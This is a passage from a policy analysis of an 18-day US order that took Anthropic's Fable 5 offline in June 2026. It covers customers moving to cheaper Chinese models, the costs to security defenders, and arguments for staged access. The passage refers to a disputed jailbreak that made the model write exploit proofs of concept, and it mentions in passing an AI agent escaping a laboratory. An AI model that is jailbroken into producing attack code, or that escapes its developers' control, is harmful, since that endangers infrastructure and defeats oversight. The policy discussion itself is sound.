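Customers who lose a model can also buy from a country that has not imposed a block. The clearest evidence comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets its users, mostly engineers, switch between hundreds of models. In the last week of June 2026, while Fable 5 was offline, Chinese models processed 25 trillion tokens (units of text) there. That was more than double the figure at the end of May and 78 per cent more than American models processed, according to KrASIA. It attributed this partly to the risk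 that Washington would suddenly cut off a service.

However, the shift had started months earlier. Forkast, citing CNBC, reported that Chinese models had accounted for at least 30 per cent of business use on OpenRouter every week since 8 February, up from 4.5 per cent in the first half of 2025. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, noted that Chinese models already held the top four places on the service in the week of the order.

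Price explains much of the shift to Chinese models. A million tokens of output cost $50 from Fable 5, $4.40 from Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and about $0.87 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro, according to Fortune (2026). Z.ai also released GLM-5.2 within days of the order, so some customers may have switched because the model was good. In one week in July, after Fable 5 had returned, Chinese models accounted for 57 per cent of the tokens that American firms used on OpenRouter. If the shutdown had been the main cause, some of the customers who switched should have gone back, though a few may have stayed away for fear of another order.

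OpenRouter's users also switch more readily than most. The payments company Ramp found that among its customers that bought AI, the share paying for platforms that offer open and Chinese models rose only from 4.5 per cent in January to 6.1 per cent in July, Fortune (2026) reported. The June order probably sped up a move to Chinese models, but nobody has shown by how much.

Most of this displacement would not defeat a safety order, because a shop that moves its customer service to a Chinese model does not help anyone attack a water plant. The order fails if attackers can get the same dangerous help abroad. Displacement may do more harm politically, because a government that sees its own companies losing customers will be more reluctant to issue another order, even a justified one.

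One remedy is to restrict foreign models too, which the United States was considering in July, according to Fortune (2026). The supply-chain rules could stop American companies from buying access from Z.ai, but a criminal with a copy of Z.ai's model weights could ignore the rules. Joint action with other governments would cover more suppliers if the countries with the best models took part. Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told Gordon that companies and governments would explore non-American models until Washington clarified its criteria for approving frontier models. Publishing those criteria would take little effort and might keep customers who feared a sudden cut-off, but not those who left because of the price.

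### What the June shutdown cost

Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised an open letter against the order, and nearly 150 security leaders signed it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They feared that AI companies would remove abilities that defenders already relied on. The disputed jailbreak let Fable 5 write a "proof of concept", a small demonstration that a flaw is real. Security teams use these demonstrations to decide what to fix. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, had seen Amazon's findings and argued that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

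The letter's signatories thought attackers would lose much less. Like Anthropic, they argued that other models could do what Amazon had made Fable 5 do, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Their argument is weaker for Mythos 5, which Stamos himself distinguished from Fable 5 because it could turn proofs of concept into complete attacks without human help. Some signatories had also warned about Mythos in April, according to a report cited in The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*.

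No one has published a count of the flaws that went unrepaired during the 18 days, or of the work that ordinary users lost. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to "hundreds of millions of people", but the company's other models stayed online, so many customers could switch to a slightly weaker one. Italian programmers' experience during the ChatGPT ban suggests that such losses can be sharp but brief. A company like Legion, which had built its product on Fable 5, could not adapt as easily as a programmer.

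Anthropic's own losses are also unclear. In the prospectus for its public share sale, it warned of "material revenue losses" from government action, but Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) shows that this phrase referred to the Pentagon dispute in February. For the June order, the company mentioned the risk of a repeat and of harm to its reputation. After the government lifted the controls, the forecasting firm FutureSearch raised its pessimistic estimate of Anthropic's value from about $627 billion towards $720 billion and kept its median estimate near $1.1 trillion. These are predictions rather than measured losses, but they suggest that most of the financial damage came from the chance that the shutdown would last.

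Staged access would reduce these harms by letting trusted defenders keep the model. In May, a group of U.S. House members (2026) had asked the national cyber director for more staged access. Staged access is most useful to organisations with their own security staff. A small-town water utility may not get access, or may have nobody who can use the model if it does.

### The case for buying time

Supporters of a block can accept nearly all of this and still want one. Suppose 1,000 water plants have flaws that Heron can exploit, and an open-weight equivalent will appear six months after Heron is ready. If Heron goes on sale immediately, attackers can start on all 1,000. If only utilities and security firms get it, and they repair 100 plants a month, 400 plants will still be vulnerable when the open-weight model arrives. If it arrives after three months instead, 700 will be.

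The benefit of a block depends on what defenders do with the time. If nobody repairs anything, all 1,000 plants are still vulnerable after six months and the block has only postponed the attacks. If the government keeps Heron from the utilities too, and they can repair only 40 plants a month with older tools, 760 will still be vulnerable. In this example, a complete block protects the plants better than an open release does, but much worse than staged access.

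A still better model will be ready by November, so the government would have to repeat the exercise indefinitely, but each repetition would give defenders the same head start. Researchers already give software companies this kind of head start when they report a flaw privately and wait for a repair before publishing it.

The open letter in OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* calls this head start "the defenders' window" and asks for a surge of work on hospitals, water treatment plants and internet infrastructure while it lasts. Anthropic also wants governments to pay for resilience, so that attacks succeed less often and do less lasting damage. Of all the remedies, this one depends least on who made the model or where, because a repaired water plant is safer whether the attack comes from a Chinese open-weight model, a stolen copy of Heron or an agent that has escaped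 from a laboratory.

However, Anthropic acknowledges that resilience measures such as disease surveillance, stockpiles and hardened infrastructure take years to build, while a block provides only three to seven months at current gaps. That is enough time to repair a good deal of software but not to stockpile vaccines, so a government that relied on a block to prevent AI help with biological weapons would need to have started stockpiling well before the model was ready.
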